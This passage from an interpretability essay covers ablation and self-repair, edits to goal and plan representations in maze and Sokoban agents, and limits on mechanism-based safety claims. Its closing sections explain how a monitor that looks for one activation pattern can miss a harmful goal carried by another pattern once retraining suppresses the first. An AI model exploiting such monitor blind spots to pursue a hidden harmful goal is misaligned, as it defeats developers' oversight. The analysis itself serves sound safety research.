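| Has a counterweight | *y* = 1 + *a* + *c*, where *a* = 1 and *c* = −*a* | 1, 1 | Disabling *a* while holding *c* at −1 reduces *y* to 0 |

The network with a backup is a case of overdetermination, like the firing squad, except that both causes are at the same level. By List and Menzies's test, neither *a* nor *b* makes a difference, since removing either one alone would leave *y* the same. But an engineer who deleted both on the basis of this test would break the network.

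Ablations can also mislead by creating activations that the network does not normally produce. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing a head's output with zeros can raise the score of the correct word even when the head had been helping to predict it.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A goal could be spread over many components too. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied another of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, whose target was a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, three distances, including the one from the cheese to the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the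 agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of them, the activations are high where the cheese is. To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, this changed the agent's most probable move at the junction in 11% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in a different place, it did so in 40%.

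They then raised a single activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. The moves on the path to each target square had an average probability of 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track it. Many partial variables therefore control the route, although changing one is enough to influence it.

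Mini and colleagues also calculated how the layer's activations change when cheese is added to a maze. Subtracting this change made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar edit for the corner worked only when they added it, so neither edit could both strengthen and weaken a goal.

It is also doubtful that these channels encode a goal. Subtracting the cheese signal often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. In the formula behaviour = *f*(*G*, *S*), the edit therefore changes the network's information about the situation *S*. It doesn't explain why the agent prefers the cheese in one maze and the corner in another, which the goal-level variable *G* would have to capture.

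### Changing a plan while the goal stays the same

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited the plans of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one bad push. The agent learned from rewards, without a built-in model of the game.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction it would next push a box off it. These predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, so the network seems to improve its plan as it computes.

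They then built puzzles with a short and a long solution. The agent normally chose the short one. At each square of the short route, they added the activation pattern for "never" that the probe had learned, and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for the direction they wanted. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they used random patterns of similar size:

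| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Control | Agent pushes a box along the long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan consists of many local variables, one or two per square, and all three layers represent them. Even so, editing just one layer is usually enough to change the agent's route, and often enough to change a box's.

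The edited agent still put the boxes on the targets, so the edit changed the plan without changing the goal. An agent that had memorised a series of moves would probably have failed. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network and found that its weights extend plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and cut them back when they meet an obstacle. The goal of filling the targets may therefore lie in the way the weights grow plans from the targets, rather than in a separate activation that could be edited.

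### Attempts to edit goals in 2026

Results from larger models are mixed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on navigating a grid. The researchers moved either the goal or the agent so that a different move became correct, then copied one layer's activations from this version into the original. The model's move did not change in any of 456 runs, so no single layer was enough to control it. As with an ablation, this does not show that those layers play no part, because other layers may have kept the original position, and the prompt still contained it.

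*When Goals Leak Across Relationships* (2026) gives clearer evidence of influence. It studies a language model that serves several clients and caches its processing of earlier text. When researchers deleted the cached state for a competing client's goal, the model's choices shifted towards the current client. Deleting the same amount of the competitor's other text had a smaller effect in all four comparisons, and deleting the current client's own goal shifted choices away from that client. A goal-level description predicts the direction of these effects. But an edit across several layers changed only 23 decisions (13.9%), so this part of the cache only partially controls the choice.

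A changed action is not necessarily evidence of a changed goal. In robot experiments, *ManipScope* (2026) replaced a network's internal representation of the near future with one from a run with a different target. The commanded joint angles changed by about 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees, but the commands moved only 0.56 millimetres closer to the other target relative to the original one, and the uncertainty interval included zero.

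### Whether redundancy limits safety claims

Some AI safety researchers argue that findings like these limit what anyone can conclude from a network's mechanism. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A safety claim based on mechanism assumes that a network's internal structure predicts its behaviour and will stay similar as systems become more capable.
2. But a network can produce the same behaviour with different activations or components. Self-repair is one example, and researchers can also train models to keep a behaviour while their activations change.
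3. So a pattern that accompanies a dangerous behaviour today may be absent tomorrow when the behaviour is still there.
4. New architectures, new tools and systems that modify themselves would make such changes more common.

They call this the multiple realizability of neural computations. One of their examples is layer normalization, which contributes to self-repair, though researchers often leave it out when they describe a model's mechanism. They want to supplement the study of mechanisms, not abandon it.

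The second step is weaker than it looks if self-repair mostly comes from counterweights. Repair is also usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components typically matter far more than the rest, so researchers can often identify them even if an ablation understates their effect. They caution that repair can be complete on some narrow tasks and may hide components of borderline importance.

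Studying one realizer can be useful even if realizers vary widely, which is why McGrath and Russin deny that multiple realizability implies methodological autonomy. The Sokoban work supports their view. After finding plans in one agent, Bush and colleagues knew what to look for elsewhere, and they report evidence of planning in a network with a different architecture. Ahmad and colleagues could likewise predict fairly well, from the weights alone, which later units would respond most strongly to the main neurons.

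### Monitors that look for one pattern

This reply is about learning how a network works. Safety claims are often negative, for example that a model is not pursuing a harmful goal, and other realizers matter a great deal for such claims. An observer can learn how pawns move from wooden ones, but a guard ordered to remove every pawn will miss any coconuts used as pawns if he looks only for the wooden shape.

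Suppose a model pursues a harmful goal in 100 of 10,000 runs, with activation pattern A in 80 of them and pattern B in the other 20. A monitor that detects A perfectly catches 80% of the harmful runs, so it is well worth having. If the developers then retrain the model until the alarms stop, they may remove A and leave B. The monitor would then miss all 20 remaining harmful runs, and the developers could mistake the lack of alarms for success. An alarm is still good evidence of the harmful goal, but the absence of alarms supports a safety claim only as far as researchers have looked for other ways the network could pursue that goal.

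A better monitor would read something the realizers share. In the toy corridor network, the patterns (2, 1) and (1, 2) both realize "seek coin". A monitor that looks for (2, 1) misses (1, 2), but one that checks whether *h*₁ + *h*₂ is positive detects both. In narrow corridors, however, (1, 2) leads to the wall, and the second monitor would wrongly predict a move to the coin. That monitor works only where the goal-level description has something like macro closure.
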